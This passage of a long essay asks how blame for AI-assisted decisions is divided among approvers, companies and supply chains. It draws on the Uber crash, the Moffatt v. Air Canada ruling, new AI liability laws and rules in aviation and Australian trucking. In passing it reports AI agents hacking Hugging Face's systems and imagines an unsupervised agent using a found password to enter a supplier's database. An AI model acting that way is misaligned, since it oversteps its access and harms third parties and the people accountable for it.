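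Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her only job had been to keep her eyes on the road. Only Vasquez was convicted, although Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

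The two sides also disagreed about what Vasquez was looking at. The authorities said she was streaming the television show *The Voice* on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she was reading a staff messaging program on a work phone. If they were right, the distraction came partly from her employer.

Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. She could have braked, probably had time to, and failed to see Herzberg largely because she was not looking. However, Elish doubts that the role was reasonable, because people are bad at taking over suddenly after a machine has been in charge. Tempe's police chief said within days of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault, about two months before the NTSB published its preliminary report on the software failures. Vasquez deserved some blame, but a criminal case against her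 alone is harder to justify.

The duty manager had less excuse than Vasquez in one respect. The company asked for a decision on every change, so there was no long idle period for attention to drift. But Vasquez could have seen the danger by looking up, while the duty manager could have studied the line about the medicines for the full thirty seconds and still not known that the cold store had failed.

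### Experiments on blame

Experiments can test Elish's suggestion that people tend to blame the human in such cases. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied handoffs, in which a machine passes control or a decision to a person. In the first study, 30 people recruited online read reports of 16 accidents involving a semi-autonomous car. In every report, the AI had told the driver to take over before the crash. The reports differed in how difficult the situation was, how much recent practice the driver had, and how soon the crash followed.

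Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. The average hardly changed when two other groups of 30 compared the driver with the AI's developers (12.5) or with the company that created the AI (15.4). In another version, 35 people gave similar answers to questions about blame, cause and legal liability.

The averages alone do not prove Avery's inference that people over-blame the driver. In some reports the driver had been in control for at least thirty minutes before the crash, so most of the fault may have been the driver's. The stronger evidence is that when people compared the driver with the AI, the average was below 28 for all sixteen accidents, including those soon after the handoff.

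The second study was closer to the rerouting example because a person approved a recommendation. It concerned bail, the money a defendant must put up to stay out of jail before trial. The 130 participants read about a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery. An adviser recommended bail of $40,000, though $5,000 was arguably more standard, and the judge followed the advice. The man could not pay and spent significant time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Researchers later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that the adviser was an AI, and half that it was a human expert.

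The average rating was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human expert, on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser). The rating for the human expert was not significantly different from an even split. Participants had read that the judge was ultimately responsible, which may have encouraged them to blame the judge. But the two versions differed only in the adviser, so this wording does not easily explain the nine-point gap. Avery suggests that people look for someone capable of acting morally. Participants rated the judge's capacity for this at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18.

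In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read about research showing that handoffs put the person receiving them at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. Those who read about the research were told outright that handoffs set people up for failure, so some may have just given the answer this implied. Still, the result suggests that jurors or managers might judge an approver differently once they understand that person's working conditions.

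These were all small online studies based on short written stories, and none measured how much people blamed the organisation that had given the person the job. Participants could blame the judge or the AI, for example, but not the court that had adopted the AI. The studies therefore show how people divide blame between a human and a machine or its makers, but not how they would divide it between a duty manager and an employer.

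Faas and colleagues studied how responsible overseers feel. Their 274 participants watched ten short flights by a simulated delivery drone. When each flight ran into trouble, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI disabled the options it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the last flight, every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

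Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had known less and had less effect on the outcome. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two options and those with six, which suggests that even a small choice matters if it is real. The number of options did not change how responsible participants thought the developer was. According to the abstract, it did not change the AI's perceived responsibility either, but the results include a difference between participants with one option and those with six.

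Participants with only one option could still reject it, but across all groups people rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest this was because doing nothing could not solve the problem, which made rejection a "pseudo-choice". The duty manager's choice was similar, since refusing the change would not have got the medicines to a working cold store.

Together, the two papers suggest that someone who can only accept or refuse a single proposal may feel little responsibility for it but still get much of the blame if it goes wrong. This weakens the argument that holding approvers accountable will make them more careful. The drone study is not conclusive, because its crashes had no real consequences and it did not measure how carefully people checked. Participants with one option made the most accurate decisions in the first nine flights, but only because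 the AI never removed the correct action.

### Approvers with time, information and power

The concept of a moral crumple zone does not excuse every approver who is blamed. Suppose the storm had affected only eight loads, so the duty manager had fifteen minutes for each. The screen lists three possible depots for every load, with the age of each depot's record, and the manager may delay any lorry without asking permission. The record for the medicines' new depot is fourteen hours old, but the manager approves all eight changes in five minutes and goes to dinner.

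This duty manager didn't know that the cold store had failed, but could easily have found out and sent the medicines elsewhere. Elish's concept applies to people with limited control, so it does not fit this case. The company may also be at fault for letting its records go out of date, but checking was the duty manager's job.

The manager with 240 changes could lose the same excuse. If the manager approved them all in the first ten minutes, each change got an average of two and a half seconds. The thirty-second limit would then be no defence, unless the manager could have done nothing useful with the remaining time.

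Responsibility also depends on seniority. A duty manager who helped choose the software and can order more staff during a storm has more control than a newcomer who would be reprimanded for holding back a single lorry. The manager is therefore much more responsible for an approval, even if both use the same button to give it.

### What the duty manager should answer for

A duty manager with 240 changes to review in two hours can fairly be held responsible for how they used the time, including whether they checked medicines before printer paper, if the screen allowed it, and whether they ignored a visible warning or something they already knew about the depot. The same applies to what they did after approving the changes. Once the lorries had left, the manager could have asked a colleague to phone the depots expecting chilled goods while there was still time to redirect the drivers.

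It would be unfair to blame the duty manager for the out-of-date record, the screen's design or the number of changes, unless they had a say in them. In the original example, if the screen showed only a green tick and the manager used the two hours sensibly, they owe the company an explanation but deserve little blame for the spoiled medicines.

The duty manager should also be honest about what they did not check. If there isn't time to examine a batch properly, the manager can tell the operations director before approving it. If the director says to send the lorries anyway, the director has accepted the risk, and the manager's approval adds very little to that decision.

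## The case that the organisation is responsible

An operations director who tells the duty manager to send the lorries without a proper check makes that decision on the company's behalf. On the third view, the company had largely made that decision already when it arranged for one person to approve every change in whatever time was left before departure, so it should answer for the mistakes this arrangement lets through.

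The company chose the rerouting system, decided how many people would be on duty in a storm and how late a lorry could leave, and keeps the savings when a run goes well. Only the company can add a second approver, change the screen or refresh the depot records every hour. After Amazon's outages, an engineer could have resolved to be more careful, but only Amazon could require peer review of everyone's work.

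Making the company pay for losses also gives it a reason to make such changes. Suppose a second approver costs £300 on a storm night and prevents, on average, £1,000 of spoilage. A company that pays for spoiled goods saves money by hiring one, but a company that can pass the loss to someone else saves £300 by not doing so. The duty manager has no budget to hire a second approver, so blaming the manager can't get one hired.

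The company can also absorb a loss that would ruin an individual. If one consignment in 10,000 spoils and each loss is £50,000, the average cost is £5 per consignment, which the company can cover through its prices or an insurance premium. A duty manager held responsible might have to pay the whole £50,000 at once.

The strongest argument for this view is that connecting what different staff knew depended on how the company organised its work. The depot staff could see that the cold store was broken, and the planner could see that the load contained medicines, but neither had any particular reason to call the other. Everyone may have done their own job reasonably well and the medicines still spoiled. If so, there is little fault to find with anyone under the first two views, but under the third we can still ask why the company relied on records that were a day old.

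### Vicarious liability and direct negligence

In common-law countries such as England, the US and Australia, a company can be liable for careless harm in two main ways. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a courier carelessly hits a cyclist while delivering parcels, the courier's employer is liable, but usually not if the courier has borrowed the van for a weekend away. A company can also be directly negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care in its own arrangements, such as how it trained its staff or designed a process.

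Vicarious liability depends on an employee having done something wrong. If the duty manager clicked past a warning that the cold store's status was fourteen hours old, the manager was probably careless, and the company would be liable. The same is true if a depot worker forgot to report the fault, or if the planner heard about it and kept quiet. The owner of the medicines could then claim from the company without suing the employee.

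But if the screen showed only a green tick and everyone else acted reasonably, no employee did anything wrong that the company could be liable for, and the software's mistake doesn't count as an employee's wrong. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by a US law firm, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore can't escape liability by arguing that the program acted on its own account, as it might with an employee who had gone off on private business. For the same reason, the owner would have to show that a person or the company was careless in using the program.

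Direct negligence is a better basis for a claim against the company when the duty manager was not at fault. A court would ask what a reasonable distribution company would have done, given how likely the harm was, how serious it would be and what it would cost to prevent. If the company has eight depots with cold stores, a clerk could phone them all in 32 minutes, at four minutes a call, while the duty manager read the changes. The duty manager might have thought of this too, but writing such an instruction in advance is much easier than improvising one in a storm. If the precaution took so little time and storms were common, the company would struggle to defend not having it.

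The owner would still have to show that the precaution would have saved the medicines. If no other working cold store was within reach, the phone calls would not have saved them.

The outcome also depends on why the record was out of date. A slow refresh would be a fault in the company's own process. If the vendor's software caused the error, the company would be negligent only if it should have noticed, for example by testing the software before relying on it. The carrier would be vicariously liable for a driver who left the medicines on a warm dock, but the distribution company usually would not, because the carrier is a separate business.

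Some obligations apply even if nobody was careless. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Dickinson Wright explains that under the Act, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind a business even if no human reviewed it. If a stock system orders 10,000 cases instead of 1,000 and the supplier accepts in good faith, the company may have to pay for all 10,000.

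### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers, and its chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that said the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

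Moffatt bought tickets there and back at the normal price and applied for the refund within days. Air Canada refused. A representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the linked page.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Press accounts often present that interpretation as the airline's own words. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

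He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay CA$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of CA$812.02.

This was a finding of direct negligence. Nobody had to identify the employee who wrote the chatbot's answer or chose the software, and Moffatt could not have. The owner of the spoiled medicines is in a similar position, since it deals with the distribution company and can't see how the planner and duty manager divided the work.

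However, the decision carries limited legal weight. It is not a court decision, as Business Law Today points out. The tribunal handles claims of up to CA$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me*, and it decided this one on written submissions. Air Canada also argued its case poorly. An employee represented the airline, which gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on its contract terms without providing a copy. A better-prepared company might at least have made the tribunal consider whether the contract terms limited what the company owed.

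In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law, which had made people liable for their pre-programmed automated tools. That seems right, and it makes the ruling more likely to survive in a higher court than the tribunal's modest status suggests. The ruling doesn't settle what happens when an employee checks the software's output first. The company might then argue that the review was its reasonable care, and the court would have to judge how good the review was.

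### California's AB 316

A California law, AB 316, bars defendants from making the kind of argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, such a defendant may not argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The state Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, and it became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

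The law removes one defence without creating a new duty. In a Senate analysis of the bill, the California Legislature (2025) started from the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The person suing must still show that the defendant was careless, or rely on some other ground for liability.

Amendments in September 2025 clarified that a defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The official text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* also allows evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". If the medicines had spoiled in California, the company could argue that they would have been lost on the closed road anyway, that it could not have foreseen the stale record, or that the carrier's driver should have refused to unload.

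Courts may find it hard to separate the argument that an AI acted autonomously from the argument that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. A company whose AI agent ignores a clear instruction will want to argue that it could not have foreseen this, using much of the same evidence it would have used to argue that the agent acted autonomously. This difficulty barely arises in the rerouting example, because the system did what its designers intended with the data it had.

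AB 316 also doesn't make the organisation responsible rather than its employees. A planner or duty manager has "used" an AI system too, and could not blame its autonomy either. The law supports the third view only in that a company can no longer defend itself against a claim by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

### Work allocated by software in New South Wales

New South Wales goes further than California by placing a duty on the business itself. In 2026 it became the first Australian state to specifically regulate the safety risks of AI and other digital work systems, according to the law firm Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* (2026). SafeWork NSW, the state's workplace safety regulator, sets out the changes in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The Act defines a *digital work system* as an algorithm,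 artificial intelligence, automation or online platform.

A new section 21A requires a business to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that work allocated by such a system does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. An addition to section 19 makes clear that a business's general duty to protect workers also covers its use of these systems. The version of the bill that passed the lower house, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), listed the risks a business must consider: excessive workloads, excessive performance metrics, excessive monitoring, and unlawful discrimination. The upper house amended the bill before it became law.

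The law firm Holding Redlich (2026) explains that a business remains responsible for safety risks even if another company's "upstream" algorithm allocates the work automatically. The EU also places duties on organisations that use certain AI systems.

The Act received assent on 18 February, but only its provisions on preparing guidelines and reviewing the law took effect then. The main duties had not started by June 2026. Holding Redlich wrote that they could begin without waiting for the guidelines, but *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, from the regulator SafeWork NSW, says all remaining provisions must wait until at least a month after the guidelines appear. The regulator's account is safer to plan around.

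The guidelines concern a new power for union officials who hold safety entry permits. These officials can already inspect a system relevant to a suspected breach. The new power would let them require the business to help them, after giving between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. That help could matter a great deal, because an outsider who can see only the approved changes will learn very little about how the software chose them.

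The Act protects workers, so it would not help the owner of the spoiled medicines. It would apply if the rerouting system gave drivers routes they could not finish without skipping rest. The duty manager is also a worker, and 240 decisions in two hours looks like an excessive workload. It would be a weak defence for the company to argue that the software allocated loads to lorries while the company itself allocated the decisions to the manager, since the business has a duty of care either way.

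The rest of Australia may follow, but slowly. Hall & Wilcox's *Model WHS Laws Best Practice Review Has Landed* (2026) reports that a review by Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, recommended a national strategy on workplace hazards from AI. The responsible ministers must agree to the recommendation, and states must then change their laws where necessary.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

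In the US, a proposed federal law would make companies responsible for hacking by their AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after a series of incidents. In one of them, OpenAI's agents attacked parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced the bill. It had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described what would happen if it did.

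US hacking laws generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, which is hard to prove when an AI agent breaks into a system and nobody at the company knew. The Hawley-Murphy bill would apply parts of the main federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Software has no state of mind, so it is odd to call an agent reckless. Hawley's own description makes more sense because it applies the word to users. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying that they would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

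Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but did not build in reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

The bill does not cover spoiled medicines, but it could affect a logistics company that tells an AI agent to find out how much stock a supplier holds, gives it broad access to company systems and leaves it unsupervised. If the agent used a password it had found to get into the supplier's database, the company might have to defend its decision to leave the agent unsupervised on that task.

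Dickinson Wright notes that no general federal law on liability for AI agents exists yet. Singapore is also at an early stage, and its Infocomm Media Development Authority addressed the subject in a discussion paper in May 2026.

### What companies agree to when they buy AI

Some AI developers have written contracts that leave their customers to pay for harm, while lawmakers consider making developers pay for more of it. Meta's new Commercial Terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, make business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features and the content they produce, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026). Separate terms require customers to cover Meta's losses and legal fees from claims arising from their use of its AI business agents. Meta also excludes liability for a customer's lost profits, as far as the law allows.

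Other vendors' terms are narrower. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, written for schools, state that the "Customer is responsible for all activity under its account" and require users to check factual claims independently before relying on them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* announces new controls, effective from 12 November, for customers who use Claude models to take physical actions autonomously.

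OpenAI changed the terms of its ChatGPT Business Hub on 18 November, hours after journalists asked about them. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that the original version might have made businesses give up some claims unrelated to the product. In the new version, the claims a business gives up are tied to its own AI agent on the service. One lawyer told Digiday that a customer could still sue for money, though this might be impractical.

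These contracts settle how the vendor and its customer divide a loss, but they do not bind the owner of the medicines, who never signed them. The owner could still claim from the distribution company and might also have a claim against the vendor. Dickinson Wright reports that a US federal court has allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. Even if an outsider successfully sued the vendor, an indemnity like Meta's could make the customer pay.

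The argument that the company is responsible because it had control is weaker when the company is small and the vendor is large. Defenders of the third view can say that the company read the terms and bought the system anyway, and a large distributor may be able to negotiate, or pay more for a vendor that guarantees how fresh its data are. But National Law Review points out that Meta treats continued use as acceptance and offers no opt-out except from its arbitration clause. It also notes that the customer carries the risk but has the least insight into how the model behaves. A haulier with five lorries that faces terms like these has chosen them only in a weak sense.

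### Penalties that miss the people who decided

Making companies pay may not affect the people who made the decisions. Suppose an executive cut the second approver to save money, received a bonus for it and left a year before the storm. The company pays for the medicines, in practice with its shareholders' money. If a public body runs the lorries, taxpayers pay, and the fine may come out of the same budget that could have funded a second approver.

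Corporate responsibility can also protect careless employees, and people who expect the company to take the blame for every mistake have less reason to take care. If the company tells everyone that it takes full responsibility, there may be no consequences for the duty manager who approved eight changes in five minutes and went to dinner, or for the planner who knew about the broken cold store and kept quiet.

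The usual reply is to give named executives personal duties. Company directors in New South Wales already have a personal duty of due diligence under the state's workplace safety law. Mondaq's *WHS Reform And Psychosocial Risk* explains that directors need meaningful information about risks such as excessive workloads, and some assurance that the company's controls work. Australian road-transport law also places duties on executives. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Dickinson Wright. Murphy has said that the heads of big AI companies should face prison time for damage their products cause.

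In the rerouting example, this duty would require the operations director to know how many changes one person approves in a storm, how old the depot records can get, and what went wrong last time. If the duty manager had asked for a second approver a month earlier, the director would need a good reason for having refused. The director would have to answer only for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent spoiled loads, not for every load that spoils.

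This meets the first objection better than a larger fine would, because it reaches a person who could have changed the process. But it has to name the right person. A "head of AI risk" with no budget and no power to delay a lorry would be another moral crumple zone. It also does not deal with the careless duty manager. The company has to judge its own employees separately from deciding what it owes to people outside.

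### Paying outsiders and judging staff

The owner of the medicines entrusted them to the company and should not have to find out whether the planner, the duty manager or a depot worker was at fault before getting an answer. If any of them was careless, the company should pay first and argue about the causes afterwards. The company should also explain the loss to the hospital. An apology that mentions a "user error" by an unnamed manager would give the hospital no way of knowing whether the next delivery is safe.

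Within the company, each person's responsibility depends on what they knew and could have done, and it need not match what the company owes. A company that owes nothing because the medicines would have spoiled anyway may still have good reason to warn a manager who ignored an alert. In some countries, an employer that has paid for an employee's carelessness can try to recover the money from that employee. Doing this routinely would return the loss to the person least able to bear it and defeat much of the purpose of making the employer liable.

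A company that investigates itself also has a conflict of interest. The operations director may choose the investigator and read the first draft of the report, and blaming the duty manager for carelessness costs the company less than concluding that every storm needs two approvers. Someone from outside the operations department should therefore lead the review and examine the time limit and the screen before examining what the manager clicked.

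Unfair blame can also cause more accidents. A depot worker who expects to get into trouble over a broken cold store has a reason to delay reporting it, and a delay like that may have spoiled the medicines in the first place.

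## The case that responsibility is shared along the chain

A company that never punishes anyone for reporting a fault can still lose the medicines, because it doesn't employ the carrier's drivers or write the vendor's software. The fourth view therefore holds that responsibility is spread along the whole chain, and that each party should answer for the part of the outcome it controls. If a depot worker reported the broken cold store late, that was a failure whatever the software later did with the record. If the driver saw that the depot had no working cold store and left the medicines on the dock anyway, the out-of-date record doesn't excuse the driver.

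Sharing responsibility also keeps more than one safeguard working. Suppose the planner, the duty manager and the driver each miss one dangerous delivery in ten. If all three check independently, only one in 1,000 gets through. If the first two stop checking because the company has made the driver responsible, the figure rises to one in ten. The checks are not independent when everyone reads the same depot record, so the driver's check is especially valuable because the driver can see the depot itself.

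One party's duty need not shrink because another party has one too. Two lifeguards at a pool each have a duty to watch all the swimmers, and neither can excuse looking away by saying the other was there. Compensation does have to be divided if several parties pay, with shares that add up to 100%, because the owner of the medicines can collect their value only once.

### Two signatures on an airline flight

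US airlines already share responsibility in this way, under rules that date from 1964. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control* makes an airline responsible for operational control of its scheduled flights, meaning authority over starting, conducting and ending them. The pilot in command and an aircraft dispatcher, a licensed specialist who follows the flight's progress from the ground, are jointly responsible for planning each flight before departure, delaying it and releasing it. Once the aircraft is in the air, the pilot is in command.

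The pilot and the dispatcher must both sign the release, and they may do so only if they both believe the flight will be safe, according to eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, the US government's online text of the rule as of July 2026. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight, but "may not delegate his authority to dispatch". On charter and cargo flights, the airline's director of operations similarly shares responsibility with the pilot, and can delegate the work of starting or diverting a flight but not the responsibility for it.

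The FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), which advises airlines and inspectors on how to apply the rules, says that pilots and dispatchers share responsibility so that close coordination will reduce errors. The dispatcher passes on weather, airport conditions and other safety information, while the pilot sees the aircraft and crew at first hand. If either thinks the flight can't continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel or replan it. Both must agree to any change that amends the release. Pilots on charter and cargo flights cannot authorise their own release, unlike engineers using Amazon's Kiro, who could approve their own runs.

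The airline still has to give its staff a fair chance of deciding well. After a fatal accident in January 2000, the NTSB recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. Under the guidance, business aims must not override the safety concerns of the pilot or dispatcher. Because an emergency greatly increases a dispatcher's workload and may lead to mistakes on other flights, the guidance also advises airlines to have procedures for passing those flights to another dispatcher. The distribution company could adopt the same procedure for storms, so that a duty manager facing 240 changes could hand some of them to a colleague.

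A rule of this kind for lorries would work best if the second person knew something that the duty manager did not. For chilled goods, a supervisor at the receiving depot would be a good choice, because they could check the cold store before agreeing. Getting a second consent for all 240 changes would take too long, but if twelve involve chilled goods, a four-minute call for each would take 48 minutes in total.

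The comparison with aviation is limited because pilots travel on the aircraft they release, and federal rules protect their right to refuse. A driver loses nothing personally if the medicines spoil, but the carrier may stop offering work to a driver who turns down too many routes. A second signature adds little beyond another name in the log if the person signing can't refuse without risking their work.

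### Ten functions in Australian road freight

Australia applies shared responsibility to lorries. Its Heavy Vehicle National Law (HVNL) covers vehicles over 4.5 tonnes everywhere except Western Australia and the Northern Territory. The official text from Queensland (2026) lists ten functions: employing a driver, engaging a self-employed driver, operating the vehicle, scheduling, sending goods, receiving them, packing them, managing a loading site, loading, and unloading. Any company or individual that performs one of these functions is a party in the *chain of responsibility*, whatever their job title.

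Each party in the chain must ensure the safety of its transport activities so far as is reasonably practicable. According to the National Heavy Vehicle Regulator's *Regulatory Advice*, this duty stays the same however many parties hold it, and nobody can transfer or delegate it. What each party must do depends on the risk and on how much that party can control or influence. A party need not take a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

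This is stricter than asking each party to answer only for its own part. The regulator says the parties should not work out who is responsible for which activity, because they share responsibility for all of it. A company cannot assume that the others are doing their jobs, and should find out how they are managing the risks. In the regulator's example, a customer orders goods from a supplier, which hires a transport operator to deliver them. These three businesses perform all ten functions between them, and both the supplier and the transport operator are schedulers.

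Drivers are not among the ten unless they also perform a listed function, such as loading. This makes it harder to use them as a moral crumple zone. They have separate duties, including a duty not to drive when tired, but the main duty falls on the people who decide what drivers have to do.

Queensland's *Proclamation* (2026) set 1 August 2026 as the start date for amendments that NHVR's *A new era of regulation* (2026) calls the most significant overhaul of heavy-vehicle regulation since the law's introduction in 2012. Queensland's *Heavy Vehicle National Law Amendment Act 2025* (2025) left the ten functions and the principles of shared responsibility unchanged but widened the duty on drivers. Big Rigs' *What to know about the amended HVNL* (2026), a trade newspaper's interview with the regulator, explains that drivers must now stay off the road if they are unfit for any reason, including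 illness and injury. Parties in the chain must ensure that their business practices do not cause or encourage anyone to drive while unfit.

Executives have their own duty, which the amendments set out in a separate provision. They must use due diligence to ensure that the company meets its main duty. That includes understanding the hazards of its transport work, providing resources and processes to deal with those hazards, and checking that people use them. A court can convict an executive even if nobody has prosecuted the company. The maximum penalty for the most serious breach is a fine of A$300,000 (before indexation), five years in prison, or both.

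Cecil (2023), a lawyer at Holding Redlich, warns in *Executive duties under the HVNL* that an executive who delegates so completely that they no longer know what safety systems the business has is showing a sign of a breach. An operations director who bought a rerouting system and never asked how it handles drivers' rest breaks would be in a weak position. But the duty has limits. Cecil describes a South Australian case in which an executive argued that the duty required her to tell third parties about safety problems, and the court disagreed. The regulator still advises parties to tell each other about known hazards.

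### The De Paoli prosecution

In *Transport for New South Wales v De Paoli Transport* (2022), the Supreme Court of New South Wales fined a company A$180,000 and two of its schedulers A$15,000 each, according to *Chain of Responsibility* (2023), an account by the Australian law firm MCW. The company ran 32 vehicles between Leeton, a town in New South Wales, and Brisbane, Sydney and Melbourne.

The company had failed to keep reviewing its risks, ensure that drivers were licensed and fit to drive, and train them to calculate their hours. The schedulers had not found out whether drivers had second jobs that might tire them. They had not allowed for delays, used a working GPS system to establish drivers' hours, or checked that drivers had filled in their logbooks correctly before giving them another trip. Prosecutors can bring such a case without a crash, because the offence is failing to manage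 the risk.

The fines suggest how shared responsibility can work in practice. The company paid twelve times as much as each scheduler, for a more serious category of offence, but its failures did not excuse theirs. Most of the schedulers' failures concerned facts they should have gathered before deciding. An AI system could produce a neat schedule without any information about a driver's second job, and a scheduler who accepted it without asking would repeat one of those mistakes.

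### If software recommends the schedule

The provisions on dispatch releases and on the ten functions do not mention AI, so how they would apply to an AI recommendation must be inferred from their wording.

The airline rule would change very little if software drafted the whole release. The FAA defines a dispatcher as someone who holds a personal certificate, so the software could not be the dispatcher. A dispatcher who signed without reading the release would have trouble claiming to believe that the flight was safe. The outcome is less clear if the dispatcher read it for thirty seconds and found nothing wrong, because the rule requires a belief but does not specify how much checking must support it.

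The airline, the dispatcher and the pilot share operational control of a flight, so a vendor of flight-planning software would have no part in it. However, an airline needs the FAA's specific approval to use a third-party vendor's weather forecast to control its flights. Under an equivalent rule, the distribution company could not rely on a vendor's data to send chilled goods until someone had tested how quickly the data showed that a cold store had broken down.

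Suppose one of the 240 changes gives a driver a detour that can't be finished within the legal limit on working hours. Under the Australian law, a scheduler is "a person" who schedules the transport of goods by the vehicle, or the driver's work and rest times, so the software is not a scheduler. The planner set up the run and the duty manager turned the software's proposal into an instruction, so both could well be schedulers, along with the company they work for. The carrier employs the driver and operates the lorry, so it would also have a duty to check the new route.

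Nobody can transfer this duty, so the planner still had it after sending the changes to the duty manager for approval. But what the law requires of each person depends on what they could control. A duty manager with thirty seconds per change might only have had to check for a warning about hours, while the company could have had the software reject any route that was too long.

The Australian law fits the spoiled medicines less well, because they spoiled through a fault at a depot. That looks more like a matter for the contract between the company and the medicines' owner. A court might accept that the law covers the risk of chilled goods spoiling on the road, since its definition of public safety includes the safety of property, and specifically of loads in vehicles.

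Whether a vendor performs one of the ten functions probably depends on how much of the work it does itself. If it only licenses software that its customer's staff run, it is supplying a tool, which is not one of the functions. If it plans routes as a service and sends them straight to drivers, it looks much more like a scheduler. It might even be an operator, which the law defines as a person responsible for controlling or directing the use of the vehicle. The vendor would reply that the customer chose the goals and could switch the service off.

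The law can also apply to people outside the chain. A person must not directly or indirectly ask, direct or require a driver or a party in the chain to do something that the person knows, or ought to know, would make the driver speed, drive while tired or unfit, or break the limits on hours. A similar ban covers contracts, and the 2025 Act doubled the maximum penalty for both to A$20,000. A vendor that knew its software ignored rest breaks might be at risk, although it would argue that a recommendation doesn't require anyone to do anything.

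A vendor may also be a "responsible person" under the law, a wider category that includes anyone who provides an intelligent transport system to a vehicle's owner or registered operator. An AI routing system might count as such a system. But the main safety duty belongs to the parties in the chain, so a vendor could be a responsible person without having that duty.

### The problem of many hands

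The more people share responsibility, the easier it is for each to say their part was too small to matter. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results.

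The rerouting example could easily turn out this way. A depot worker reports the fault at the end of a shift instead of the beginning. An engineer at the vendor puts off adding a limit on the age of records until a later version. The planner includes chilled goods in the run, as usual, and the duty manager spends an average amount of time on a line that looks ordinary. Each lapse is minor, and each person can truthfully say the medicines would have survived if one of the others had acted differently. The blame they deserve between them may seem far too small for a hospital left without its medicines.

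Splitting the cost of a loss can also discourage precautions. Suppose a second approver costs the company £300 on a storm night and prevents £1,000 of spoilage on average. If the company bore only a quarter of each loss, the approver would save it £250, less than the £300 it would spend. The other parties would save £750 between them, but none of them can put another approver in the company's office.

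Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because that can mean blaming someone who had no way of knowing about the problem. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible, because that treats careless and careful members alike.

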